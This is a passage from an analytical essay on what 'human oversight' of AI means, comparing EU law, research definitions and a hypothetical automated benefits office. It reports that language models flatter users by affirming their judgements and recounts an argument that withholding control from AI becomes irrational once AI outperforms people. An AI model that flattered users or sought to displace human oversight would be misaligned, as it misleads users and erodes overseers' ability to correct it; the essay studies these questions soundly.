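This is partly right, but it applies to Anthropic too. OpenAI had released a feature in April that lets a second agent approve many of its coding agent's actions. Anthropic offers an "auto mode" for its coding agent, which it presents as a safer way to skip permissions. Both companies were reducing human control over individual steps while defending human control over society. Those positions are consistent, but a customer could not use the phrase "human control" to tell their products apart. Both companies also had commercial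 reasons to sound reassuring. They compete with each other, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time the week before.

The quarrel goes back to the old question of what oversight is for. Mills sets out the case that refusing to give AI control becomes irrational, or even unethical, once it demonstrably prevents disasters or cures diseases better than people do. That follows fairly directly if the only purpose of oversight is to reduce errors, and the robot in *The Off-Switch Game* would reason the same way. Amodei's public answer relies instead on legitimacy, comparing rule by AI to an efficient autocracy. This is closer to the reasoning behind Europe's right against automated decisions, which never depended on people being more accurate.

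The line between a task and government is harder to draw in a public office, where deciding one benefit claim is a task but deciding every claim in a country, including what counts as a good excuse, is a large part of governing. If each office automated its own claims because the agent made fewer mistakes, a country could hand over most of its welfare system without any minister or parliament deciding to. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears something similar, that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand the systems that run finance and politics. Approving individual steps would do little to prevent that. It would take somebody with the power that the EU's expert group called human-in-command, who could look at all the automated tasks together and take some back.

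## Proposals to fix the vocabulary, 2024 to 2026

In November 2026, executives at rival AI companies could all defend human control while their products offered customers less of it. Since 2024, researchers have been trying to define the terms for human oversight precisely enough for a regulator or auditor to use. They agree that a human's presence is not enough, but disagree on what to call it when a person watches a running system and stops it.

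Suppose the benefits office drops the signatures. The system now pays or refuses each claim by itself, at about 125 claims an hour, while a supervisor watches a live display of the results. At ten o'clock, refusals for late payslips start to climb. She opens a few files, finds that the system is misreading dates on a new form, and presses the stop button at 10:40. In those forty minutes, the system has decided about 83 claims, some wrongly.

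### What the supervisor needs

The AI Act requires effective oversight without defining it. Shortly before the EU adopted the Act, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offered a definition for standards bodies, regulators and courts. They took reducing risk to be the main objective of oversight and asked what a person needs in order to achieve it. They arrived at four conditions:

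1. **Causal power:** the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
2. **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including which risk is imminent and what would avert it.
3. **Self-control:** the person can decide on an action and carry it out.
4. **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving suitable weight to other people's interests.

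The supervisor meets all four, but any of them could have failed. The stop button might not have worked, or the display might have shown only the number of claims processed. The shift might have been too dull for any normal person to keep watching. Or the office might have paid her per completed claim, giving her a reason to let the system run.

Sterz and colleagues treat the first three conditions as a definition of moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. The original caseworkers lacked epistemic access because they had 2.4 minutes per claim and no information about how the system treats late documents. By this definition, they were neither effective nor morally responsible for wrong refusals they had no way to recognise. An office that blamed them would be using them as what Elish called a moral crumple zone.

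The 2024 paper also lists sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight, such as training, exhaustion and time pressure. Some can do either. For example, people who have to justify their overrides may pay closer attention, or they may avoid overriding the system so they don't have to file a report.

Sterz and colleagues compared their conditions with Article 14 and found that most of its list matched the first three. The list barely addressed intentions and did not mention understanding the system's inputs, which the supervisor needed when the form changed. Sterz and colleagues left open how much of each condition is enough, and they acknowledged that they had defined *effective* oversight but said much less about what makes something oversight at all.

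### Control or oversight?

Manheim and Homewood (2025) wrote *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* for developers, companies that use AI, auditors and regulators. They borrowed their terms from research on company boards, where control means the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action" and oversight means monitoring what other people do.

In AI, control covers operational measures that people take before or during use to prevent failures, such as programmed limits, human approval of each result and shutdown procedures. Oversight covers measures taken afterwards or as part of governance to find failures, repair them or give people a reason to avoid them. These include audits, incident reports, legal liability and appeals to a human. Manheim and Homewood use "supervision" to mean control and oversight together.

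Pressing the stop button is therefore control, but what the supervisor was doing before that is harder to classify. Their short definition puts real-time measures under control, but their longer scheme also includes "active oversight", in which a person monitors a running system and can trigger control. On that reading, the supervisor oversees the system until 10:40 and then controls it. When her staff reopen the 83 claims the next day, that is oversight again.

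Baum and Laux distinguish being "in the loop" from being "on the loop" by a person's causal role instead of by timing. A caseworker is in the loop if the system needs her signature, while a supervisor is on the loop if the system produces results without her but she can prevent or change them. The same distinction separates levels 5 and 6 on the engineers' scale of automation.

A person on the loop is an overseer only if she is also prepared for the role and able to monitor the system consciously and intervene, so as to "substantially reduce AI-induced risks". A visitor standing next to the stop button would be on the loop but would not be an overseer. For someone who meets the standard, both watching the system and stopping it count as oversight, and so does watching carefully and rightly deciding not to intervene.

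Baum and Laux add a second distinction, between people who judge independently of the system and people who judge through it. They describe a clinician who has worked with an early-warning system for so long that the clinician has adopted its criteria for which patients are in danger. The supervisor could have a similar problem if everything she knows about a normal refusal rate comes from the display. She would still be on the loop, but she would be less useful as an independent check.

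The two schemes also classify limits set in advance differently. If the office forbids the system to refuse anyone who has sent a hospital letter, Manheim and Homewood would count the programmed limit as control. Baum and Laux would treat it as a way of being on the loop, as long as somebody reviews how the limit works and can revise it. They call this mode "anticipatory", and Baum and colleagues later built their account of overseeing agents on it. Manheim and Homewood, however, use "anticipatory" for reviews after a failure that encourage companies to take more care next time.

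Baum and Laux hoped to help several disciplines understand one another and to help people turn legal requirements into system designs. They did not set out to interpret the AI Act's own terms, but they do claim that oversight in the legal sense is a demanding form of being on the loop. Article 14's rule on biometric identification fits this claim badly. The rule appears in an article on human oversight, yet it puts people in the loop, because two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Baum and Laux could reply that those two people may also be overseers, but the strictest measure in the article is still a requirement to have people in the loop.

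### What an auditor would conclude

The choice of vocabulary can change the result of an inspection.

| Arrangement | Manheim and Homewood | Baum and Laux |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers must sign every result | Control, if they can really use their judgement | In the loop, which is not oversight in itself |
| A supervisor watches the system run | Active oversight | Oversight, if she is prepared and able to intervene |
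| The supervisor stops it | Control | Oversight, on the same condition |
| A panel hears appeals against refusals | Oversight | Probably not oversight, unless the panel also monitors the system |

An auditor who follows Manheim and Homewood could judge the same office differently from one who follows Baum and Laux. In one hypothetical office, caseworkers sign every result and a panel hears appeals, but nobody monitors the system as a whole. An auditor who follows Manheim and Homewood would find oversight there, but one who follows Baum and Laux would probably find no overseer. In another office, a trained supervisor can stop the system, but claimants cannot appeal. The Baum and Laux auditor would find an overseer there, while the Manheim and Homewood auditor would ask what the office does for people the system has already refused.

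This matters most when a contract or company policy asks for "human oversight" without further detail. A company might meet Manheim and Homewood's short definition with appeals and a yearly audit but no way to stop the system, or Baum and Laux's with a supervisor and a stop button but no appeals. The lack of a way to stop the system is less of a danger under Article 14, which explicitly lists intervening and stopping. But a regulator who adopted Manheim and Homewood's terms would have to explain that much of an article called "Human oversight" is about control.

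Suppose instead that the supervisor had noticed the problem only at two in the afternoon, after some 500 claims. Manheim and Homewood would point to a mismatch of speed, because the harm arrived faster than a person could understand it and react. The obvious remedy would be an automatic limit on sudden changes in the refusal rate. Under Baum and Laux's definition, an investigation would first have to establish whether she was ever in a position to reduce the risk substantially. If she was not, the office had no overseer that morning, even if her job title suggested otherwise.

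Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory where people inspect the products of an automated line. Management can describe this as one system with a human in the loop, or as an automated line with separate human oversight. Either description is acceptable, they argue, if the company also states clearly what the method is for and how it works. They provide a form for recording when each method operates, which risks it addresses, what people do, what it depends on, how it could fail, and how and when it will be reviewed. They also propose a five-level scale for judging a company's supervision. At the lowest level, a company has not defined its risks, and an auditor should regard any controls it has as "safety-washing".

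One proposal for companies with no better measure is to multiply three rates: coverage, detection and remediation. If a manager reviews 20% of refusals, spots 60% of the wrong ones among them and corrects 90% of those, then 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 11%, of all wrong refusals are corrected. An auditor could use this figure with either vocabulary, but it leaves out correct decisions that a reviewer wrongly overturns, which can outnumber the corrections.

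### A definition for a research field

In the summer of 2025, 29 researchers met for a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to establish what they called a science of human oversight. The resulting framework, published in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), defines human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when necessary, and they are effective if they make harm less likely or less severe.

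The 2026 definition judges effectiveness by results, while Sterz and colleagues had defined it in 2024 by the condition of the person overseeing the system. A well-informed, attentive and well-meaning supervisor might still add more errors than she removes, as many reviewers in experiments have done. An auditor could show that her oversight was ineffective under the 2026 definition by counting the errors, but under the 2024 definition would have to argue that she lacked sufficient knowledge.

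Gaube and colleagues treat halting a process as a kind of intervention, so the supervisor's use of the stop button counts as oversight. They also include much of what Manheim and Homewood meant by the word. Their scheme has at least three layers. The supervisor works in the real-time layer, an engineer who finds out why the system misread the dates in the systemic layer, and a compliance officer who then orders new tests in the compliance layer. This seems more practical than choosing between the other two proposals, because the office needs all three people. But an office that tells a regulator it has "oversight" conveys very little unless it also specifies the layer.

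The framework includes a template for developers, deployers, auditors and regulators. Gaube and colleagues tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in exposed the risk that two official overseers would each leave a problem to the other. That is a good reason to use the template, though they have not shown that organisations that fill it in catch more failures.

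The word "deliberate" narrows the definition to oversight that an organisation assigns to particular people. At the seminar, Motahhare Eslami of Carnegie Mellon University used the term "everyday oversight" for users investigating and publicising harms that formal audits miss, according to the seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, *Challenges of Human Oversight*. Nobody assigned these users to the task. If claimants compared their refusals online and discovered the problem with the new form before the supervisor did, they would not be overseers under the framework. They would fall into the kind of leftover category that Star recommended looking for.

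It is also unclear how much common ground the definition represents. Six people at the seminar worked on defining oversight. Four of them had co-written the 2024 paper, and a fifth was Laux. Three of the four proposals have the same aim, which is unsurprising given this overlap, and their agreement is weaker evidence of common ground than it would be if separate groups had reached it.

Other researchers have started to use these terms, although the first clear example comes from the same circle. For *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), Faas, Dargasz and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months. Each week, the tutors reviewed at least five conversations between students and an AI learning assistant and gave feedback on its answers. Using Baum and Laux's taxonomy, Faas and colleagues classify this as asynchronous on-the-loop oversight, in which people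 review a system's past behaviour to correct its future behaviour.

But the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback first, and used it to update the assistant only once. The tutors doubted that their work made any difference, and still did after the interface was redesigned. Faas and colleagues conclude that this was a problem with the oversight itself. For most of the semester, the tutors had little of the causal power over the assistant that Sterz and colleagues' first condition requires. The case suggests that even a carefully defined label can easily overstate what people are able to do.

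### The people around the system

All these definitions start with a system and somebody assigned to watch it. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, an essay for readers interested in automated government, Banks (2026) argues that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships between people. Banks names three: those among the professionals who use a system, between those professionals and its developers, and between the professionals and the people their decisions affect.

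The argument rests on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields such as radiology, policing and law develops through interactions with others. If they are right, training one supervisor and giving her authority will not be enough. She might recognise the date problem only because a caseworker had mentioned the new form, or because she knows an engineer who can tell her what the system reads. Banks worries that AI will weaken such contacts, because a precise score or a fluent answer gives people less reason to ask a colleague. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than humans did, and users preferred the models that did so.

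Banks's essay gives an auditor questions such as whom the supervisor talks to and whether anyone tells her when she is wrong, and it does not need to settle whether pressing the stop button is control or oversight. These questions would be hard to write into a standard, because an office could record that caseworkers and developers meet every month without learning whether they say anything useful. The essay also does not test its theory, and a study of how chatbots flatter their users is only indirect evidence about overseers. Still, it explains how an overseer comes to know enough to intervene, which the other accounts mostly treat as background.

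### Is the aim to reduce risk?

Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, a legal scholar who co-wrote the 2024 paper, told the Dagstuhl seminar that oversight could serve at least five objectives: reducing risk, making AI trustworthy, supporting human agency and autonomy, keeping AI human-centred, and ensuring accountability. She added that the AI Act's concept was much narrower. The seminar's definition kept the objective of reducing risk.

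Sterz and colleagues had been open about making the same choice, writing that other definitions were possible. They saw no obvious conflict between reducing risk and the other objectives. Often there is none, because a supervisor who catches wrongly refused claims also helps the claimants. The conflict appears when the system correctly refuses a claim without anyone hearing the claimant. The supervisor may meet all four conditions, see no error and properly do nothing. By the 2024 definition her oversight is effective, but someone who thinks oversight should give people a hearing would say that no oversight has taken place.

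One defence of the definition is to widen the meaning of "risk". Gaube and colleagues include unfair and degrading outcomes among the risks of AI, and a refusal without a hearing might count as degrading, which would bring the claimant's complaint inside the definition. But people who disagree about whether a hearing matters will then disagree about whether its absence is a harm, and the definition does not settle that question. Langer and colleagues record a similar point from the seminar's legal working group, that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a normative judgement.

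Baum and Laux's distinction between gates and switches avoids this difficulty. An engineer who wants fewer errors and a lawyer who wants claimants heard can both use it, and it clears up confusion about who is "in the loop". Baum and Laux bring in the aim of oversight only when they define an overseer. They then suggest that a well-run arrangement under Article 14 may protect people better than the human involvement that Article 22 of the GDPR seems to require. That is plausible if protection means fewer wrong decisions, but a supervisor watching a chart gives a claimant no chance to explain a stay in hospital.

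Manheim and Homewood assume somewhat less. They count both actual harm and breaches of ethical or governance standards as failures, though someone still has to set those standards. An office that promised every claimant a hearing, for example, would fail if it skipped one. They treat accountability as a further requirement that oversight can support, and say that neither oversight nor control can determine whether an AI system should be used at all. The EU's expert group had included that decision in oversight, under the name human-in-command.

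Banks changes who matters to oversight more than its purpose, since the relationships are still meant to help people prevent harm. In an earlier article on courts, *Judges-in-the-loop?* (2026), Banks argues that oversight should also protect judicial values. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) goes further by connecting oversight with well-being. It includes in oversight people's ability to recognise when a situation calls for reflection or restraint, and to restrain both the system and their own demands on it. This allows for purposes that the risk-based definitions omit, but an auditor would struggle to tell whether an office had complied.

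Article 14 makes risk reduction the aim of human oversight, so someone applying the article can reasonably do the same. Making that aim part of the definition of "human oversight" for a whole research field is a bigger step. A caseworker whose job is to hear claimants and answer for the result would then have to show that this work reduces risk before anyone could call it oversight.

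## Did the meanings settle too early?

People who define oversight as reducing risk may have weighed the alternatives first, or the alternatives may have dropped out before anyone compared them. The claim that the meanings of oversight settled too early rests on three premises:

1. AI safety researchers, AI ethicists and EU lawmakers each hardened their own meaning of human oversight.
2. Because they shared a word, they overlooked how much the meanings differed.
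3. As a result, choices that needed a debate did not get one, such as whether oversight is there to reduce errors or to give people a hearing.

### Has anything closed?

An obvious objection to the charge of premature closure is that the meanings are still disputed. Definitions published since 2024 conflict over whether stopping a system counts as oversight. Courts are still interpreting the GDPR, and the standards writers have not finished.

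This reply is right about the ethicists. Diplomats and philosophers never agreed on what meaningful human control requires, and Koulu and Green attacked the idea of relying on a human overseer at all. No ethicist could cite one definition and expect the others to accept it, so the first premise is false for ethicists.

For lawmakers, the meaning largely did settle too early. Article 14 of the AI Act sets an aim (reducing risks) and a method (designing systems so that people can effectively oversee them), and lawmakers changed neither when they amended the Act in 2026. The standards committee is working out what "effectively" means, but it cannot change the aim. Providers will have to comply with the article even if scholars continue to disagree with it.

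AI safety is a harder case. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes the field as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. The paper examines four things that sustain it: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. It gives the imagined example of a computer science student who reads books like *Superintelligence* with a student group, takes a job building language models, and spends free time reading safety papers on the community's forums. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* adds that researchers who built their own institutions outside universities left behind academia's problems but may also have lost some of its strengths.

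Someone who enters the field this way probably also learns what counts as an oversight problem, and a prize rewards people for answering a question as the organisers wrote it. The meaning of "oversight" could plausibly become fixed as a result, but Ahmed and colleagues studied the community as a whole, not its use of the word.

In AI safety research, the meaning of oversight settled only in part. Between 2016 and 2025, "scalable oversight" first meant rationing human attention, then supervising more capable systems, and later having weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. Researchers didn't arrive at the new meanings by arguing that the old definition was wrong. The part that settled was the idea that overseeing a system mostly means judging its output.

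### How far apart the fields are

The second premise is more plausible if people who use the same word rarely discuss what they mean by it. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked for this separation in co-authorship records. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 609 of the 6,442, or 9.5%, matched keywords from both fields.

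They then linked the 4,564 authors who had at least two of these papers to their co-authors. They report that 83.1% of the links joined two people in the same field. If two groups of similar size mixed at random, the figure would be about 50%. To test other measures of separation, they compared the real network with copies in which they had shuffled the authors' fields.

| Measure | Real network | Shuffled fields |
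|---|---|---|
| Pairs of one safety and one ethics author linked within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Shortest routes between the fields that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| The same, for the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |

The connection between the fields depends on a few brokers, which is why Roytburg and Miller call it fragile. But the shuffled networks depend on them almost as much, so the dependence seems to come mostly from a few people having a great many co-authors.

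The 83.1% figure also needs some caution. Authors are assigned to a field based on the keywords in their papers. Co-authors share the keywords of their joint paper, which pushes them towards the same label whatever else they work on. Shuffling removes that similarity, so the real network will look more divided than the shuffled version. Also, 51% of the 4,564 authors had matched keywords from both fields.

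Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the content of 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with that of 1,780 safety papers. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mentioned the other field. A language model then scored how seriously each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. By those scores, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged. Only 59 did what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call critical bridging, seeking common ground while being open about disagreements.

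They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the scores can't show whether anyone refused. A paper on the mathematics of neural networks would count as disengaged even if it had no reason to discuss discrimination. They also checked 272 papers by hand. Their agreement with the model was fairly low at first and improved after they read its written explanations and changed some of their own scores.

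The two fields are clearly separate, though probably less so than the headline figures suggest. Their subject matter doesn't fully explain the separation. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition of AI safety that covers any project aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This would include much of AI ethics, and they argue that it conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field.

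### Does the shared word mislead anyone?

Separation doesn't prove the second premise, because two fields can ignore each other and still know that they mean different things. There is more direct evidence in *Mind the Gap!*, where Roytburg and Miller list accountability in ethics and scalable oversight in safety as a point where the fields converge, because both concern "reliable human supervision of complex systems". But scalable oversight can involve one model judging another, possibly with no human supervisor, and accountability is about who answers for a result. If two researchers who want to reconcile the fields treat these as the same problem, the vocabulary is probably misleading other people too.

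Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, find a similar confusion in "human in the loop". Someone whose friends keep them in the loop receives information and usually doesn't have to act. In an engineer's control loop, information comes in and instructions go back out. Most decision systems have no such return path. The decision to refuse a claim, for example, doesn't feed back into the records it was based on. Wilson and colleagues think that companies and commentators use the phrase to make systems sound safe, much as "greenwashing" makes products sound clean. They note that a proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to claim that one did.

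Specialists were often less confused. The US delegation explained in 2018 why it preferred "judgment" to "control", and Baum and Laux built a taxonomy because people were using "in the loop" inconsistently. So the word seems to have obscured the difference mainly for people who don't study definitions, including customers and newspaper readers.

There may also have been no disagreement to hide. Safety researchers want to know how to supervise a system that is better than its supervisor, while ethicists want to know what an organisation owes someone it refuses. A paper on the first question is not at fault for ignoring the second. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found many such separate problems. For example, concern about colluding AI agents appeared mostly in the safety papers, and concern about people who have no way to challenge an automated decision appeared mostly in the ethics papers.

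But they also found shared problems, such as opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. Both ethicists and safety researchers think current governance is inadequate, but ethicists mostly want someone to be liable, while safety researchers mostly want systems to be robust. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want a vocabulary that separates disputes about facts from conflicts of values, so that cooperation does not produce a "false consensus".

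### Scoring the benefits office

It is easier to tell whether the communities really disagree when they all judge the same arrangement. The table shows how the original benefits office, where caseworkers sign every result, does on two tests from each community. A pass scores 1, a failure 0 and an arguable case ½.

| Community | Test | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Does the system accept correction and shutdown? | Yes, since it only screens forms and cannot interfere | 1 |
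| AI safety | Can the overseers tell good recommendations from bad ones? | Mostly not, in the time they have | 0 |
| AI ethics | Does the result respond to the relevant moral reasons? | No, since a hospital letter makes no difference | 0 |
| AI ethics | Does one person understand the system and accept responsibility for it? | No | 0 |
| EU law | Did the provider build in the abilities that Article 14 lists? | Yes, if it supplied instructions, an override and a stop button | 1 |
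| EU law | Did the office give overseers the competence, authority and support that Article 26 requires? | Arguable, because the Act sets no staffing level | ½ |

The office scores 1 out of 2 for safety, 0 for ethics and 1½ for law. Other tests would give different totals, and the legal score depends on the provider being diligent. But the three communities would also rebuild the office differently. A safety researcher might add a second model to argue for the claimant. An ethicist might send late documents to someone with time to read them and make one manager answer for the results. A lawyer might start with the provider's instructions and the caseworkers' training records.

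The communities disagree about whether the arrangement works, so this is a real difference by the standard that Pinch and Bijker borrowed from Mulkay. But an office with enough money could make all these changes. To find a conflict, we need cases where satisfying one community means failing another.

### Nine jobs for one human

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine roles that lawmakers might want a human to play, which makes such cases easier to find. The three American law professors say they disagree about how useful algorithms are, and they take no side on whether a person or a machine should decide.

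| Role | What it would mean in the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch mistakes, bias and unusual circumstances |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it breaks down |
| Justificatory | Give claimants reasons |
| Dignitary | Treat the claimant as a person and not just a file |
| Accountability | Answer for the result, or take the blame |
| Stand-in | Show that the office has done something about automation |
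| Friction | Slow the system down |
| Warm body | Keep a job |
| Interface | Help claimants deal with the system |

The roles require different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who gives reasons must understand the result but doesn't need to be able to change it, and someone who is there only to take the blame doesn't need to do either. The original caseworkers could slow the system down, keep their jobs, take the blame and show that the office had done something, all without reading any claims.

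Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify what role the human is meant to play, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the human is succeeding. They thought the 2021 draft of the AI Act mixed the goal of correcting the system's output with that of protecting people's dignity, and made nobody responsible for the people and the machine as a whole. The final Act partly addresses the second complaint by giving deployers more duties, but it still does not specify the human's role.

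### Two cases that force a choice

Suppose the benefits system works alone and gets 100 of the day's 1,000 claims wrong. The office then hires enough caseworkers to speak to every claimant before deciding each claim. Claimants feel heard, and some supply facts the system missed. But the caseworkers also misjudge people, and errors rise to 130, with more wrong refusals than before.

If oversight means judging outputs well, the office should drop the hearings. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which counts oversight as meaningful only if it improves decisions, would have to agree, and the stated aim of Article 14 supports the same conclusion. Someone who values the dignitary role could argue for keeping the hearings, as could someone who defends Article 22 of the GDPR because they think a machine alone should not judge a person. Crootof and colleagues call giving up accuracy for dignity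 "debatably worthwhile", and it is hard to give a much more definite answer that applies in general.

The office could reduce the conflict by phoning only the people whom the system marks for refusal. The hearings could then only overturn refusals, so any extra errors would cost the public money rather than leave claimants unable to pay their rent.

People sometimes prefer the less accurate option. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, reports that Flint, Michigan, had an effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave it up under pressure from residents and went back to human judgement, which found defective pipes at a far lower rate. The tool assessed pipes rather than people, so dignity in the usual sense can't explain this preference. The residents may have distrusted a choice they couldn't follow.

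The second case is an AI reviewer that outperforms human reviewers. It catches 90 of the system's 100 errors and makes only 5 of the 900 correct results wrong, which leaves 15 errors a day. Safety researchers who define scalable oversight as one AI system supervising another could call this excellent oversight, provided the reviewer doesn't share blind spots with the first system that the test missed. Article 14 would still require that people be able to oversee the whole arrangement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of meaningful human control might allow it, as long as the result responds to the right reasons and some person understands both systems and takes responsibility for them.

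It is still unsettled whether human oversight requires a person for its own sake or only as a means to fewer errors. If the person is only a means, the office should replace the caseworkers as soon as something else makes fewer errors. But if claimants are entitled to have a person judge them, even a very low error rate wouldn't justify replacing the caseworkers. Executives argued about a larger version of this question in November 2026. By then, researchers had been using models as overseers since at least 2023. They usually explained the choice by cost, speed or expected future practice, and seldom asked whether the overseer ought to be a person.

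### What the legal critics add

Lawyers have debated that question more directly. Huq examined four possible grounds for a right to a human decision: overall accuracy, the person's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and wider social costs. Huq argues that none of them justifies a general right, and would usually prefer a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". The office with the AI reviewer might satisfy that right, but this would do little for a claimant who wants to speak to someone.

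In *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), Jeremias Adams-Prassl reviews the reasons for Article 22, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that the right has "failed on all counts". The experiments on reviewers offer a good deal of support for this conclusion about accuracy, but it seems less secure about dignity, since most of them did not measure whether anyone felt respected. Adams-Prassl would replace the general right with human involvement before, after and above the loop. In the benefits office, that could mean people helping to set the rules before the system runs, a proper appeal afterwards, and a minister with the power to withdraw the system.

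Goldenfein (2026) argues in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making) that treating oversight as one thing hides three different legal arrangements. The law may require a human as the final decision-maker, as a system operator, or as an input in a supply chain. The caseworkers who sign results are final decision-makers, and a supervisor who watches a live display is a system operator. The supply-chain arrangement might cover a contractor's staff who check results as a service the office buys. Each arrangement gives the overseer a different relationship to the organisation that controls the system and a different share of the blame.

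Goldenfein thinks studies consistently show that human oversight does not improve performance. That is too strong, since child welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many wrong risk scores. But Goldenfein's argument about organisations doesn't depend on this claim, because managers can use human oversight to balance compliance, efficiency and liability even if it doesn't improve performance.

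These critics make the third premise hard to accept as it stands. Huq's criticism and Koulu's warning both appeared in 2020, before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The debate took place mostly among people who were not writing the rule. The EU's expert group changed the purpose of oversight between its two drafts, and the Commission changed it again in 2021, but accounts of the drafting mention no dispute over either change.

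### What can be said for settling

A defender of the shared word could reply that avoiding this dispute was useful. All 52 members of the expert group signed one text, partly because each could read "oversight" in their own way. If they'd had to choose between reducing errors and giving people a hearing as the purpose of oversight, they might have produced nothing, and the AI Act might have no article on human oversight. A claimant with a vague safeguard can at least go to court over what it means, as OQ did with "decision" in the SCHUFA case. Grinnell's museum in Berkeley also ran for decades without its contributors agreeing on a purpose.

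This argument is persuasive about legislation but much less so about research, because a boundary object has to help people work together. With only 59 bridging papers among more than 3,500, there is little sign that "oversight" has helped safety and ethics researchers do so.

Lawyers could add that somebody has to settle the terms eventually. A provider needs to know what an authority will check before it builds a system, and an authority can't fairly punish a company for missing a standard that philosophers are still debating. Waiting for agreement would leave people unprotected. That is right, and Crootof and colleagues give an example of a regulator settling terms well. US rules for systems that automatically stop trains require designers to keep the operator involved for at least thirty minutes at a time and to allow for people's imperfect memory.

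But the railway regulator had one main aim, to prevent accidents. Article 14 lists abilities the overseer should have without specifying which job they are for, and Crootof and colleagues doubted that anyone could verify whether a human was protecting fundamental rights when people disagree about what fairness requires. The need for enforceable law justifies settling on a meaning, but not leaving the overseer's job unspecified.

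The first premise therefore holds for EU law but not for ethics. In safety research, it holds for the idea that overseeing means judging outputs. The second holds in a weaker form, because the shared word misled outsiders more than specialists. The third holds only if it is about the people who wrote the rules and designed the tests. Even then, the case against Article 14 is incomplete. The article mentions automation bias, so it didn't completely hide the weak assumption. Its duties also don't apply until December 2027, so no provider has yet passed with an office like this one.

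In Michigan, for example, the unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to find benefit fraud and start taking money from people's wages and tax refunds, with no human involved. According to Crootof and colleagues, an audit later found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud. That was a large improvement on MIDAS alone, but if the new reviewers did no better than the earlier ones, more than four in ten findings would still be wrong even though each had a human in the loop.

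### Who was absent

MIDAS formally gave the people accused in Michigan a chance to respond by sending them questionnaires. But it often sent these to mailboxes that nobody checked, and it treated a missing reply as grounds to go ahead, so the accused gained real influence only by suing.

Others entered the history of oversight in the same way. OQ went to court over her credit score, and drivers for Uber and Ola did so over decisions about their work and pay. By then the harm had happened, and the courts could only interpret rules that other people had written. Affected people had some representation on the EU's expert group through consumer organisations and trade unions, but none of the group's three definitions of oversight gave them a role.

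Researchers have also mostly left out the people a decision is about. Wilson and colleagues observe that hardly anyone describes these people as "in the loop". In the collection that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied, methods for involving affected people appeared only in the ethics papers. Writing about participation also doesn't mean that claimants take part. The dignitary role on Crootof and colleagues' list exists for the claimant's sake, but lawmakers and scholars decide what dignity requires.

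Huq retells the data scientist Cathy O'Neil's story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because "one conscientious human being" looked into it. Taylor needed someone with time and a reason to doubt the result. She could probably have explained the error faster than any reviewer could have found it.

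Claimants might well disagree about the two cases. Someone whose rent is due tomorrow may prefer the fast system that makes 100 errors, while someone whose illness doesn't fit the form may prefer to talk to a caseworker, even if the office then makes 130 errors.
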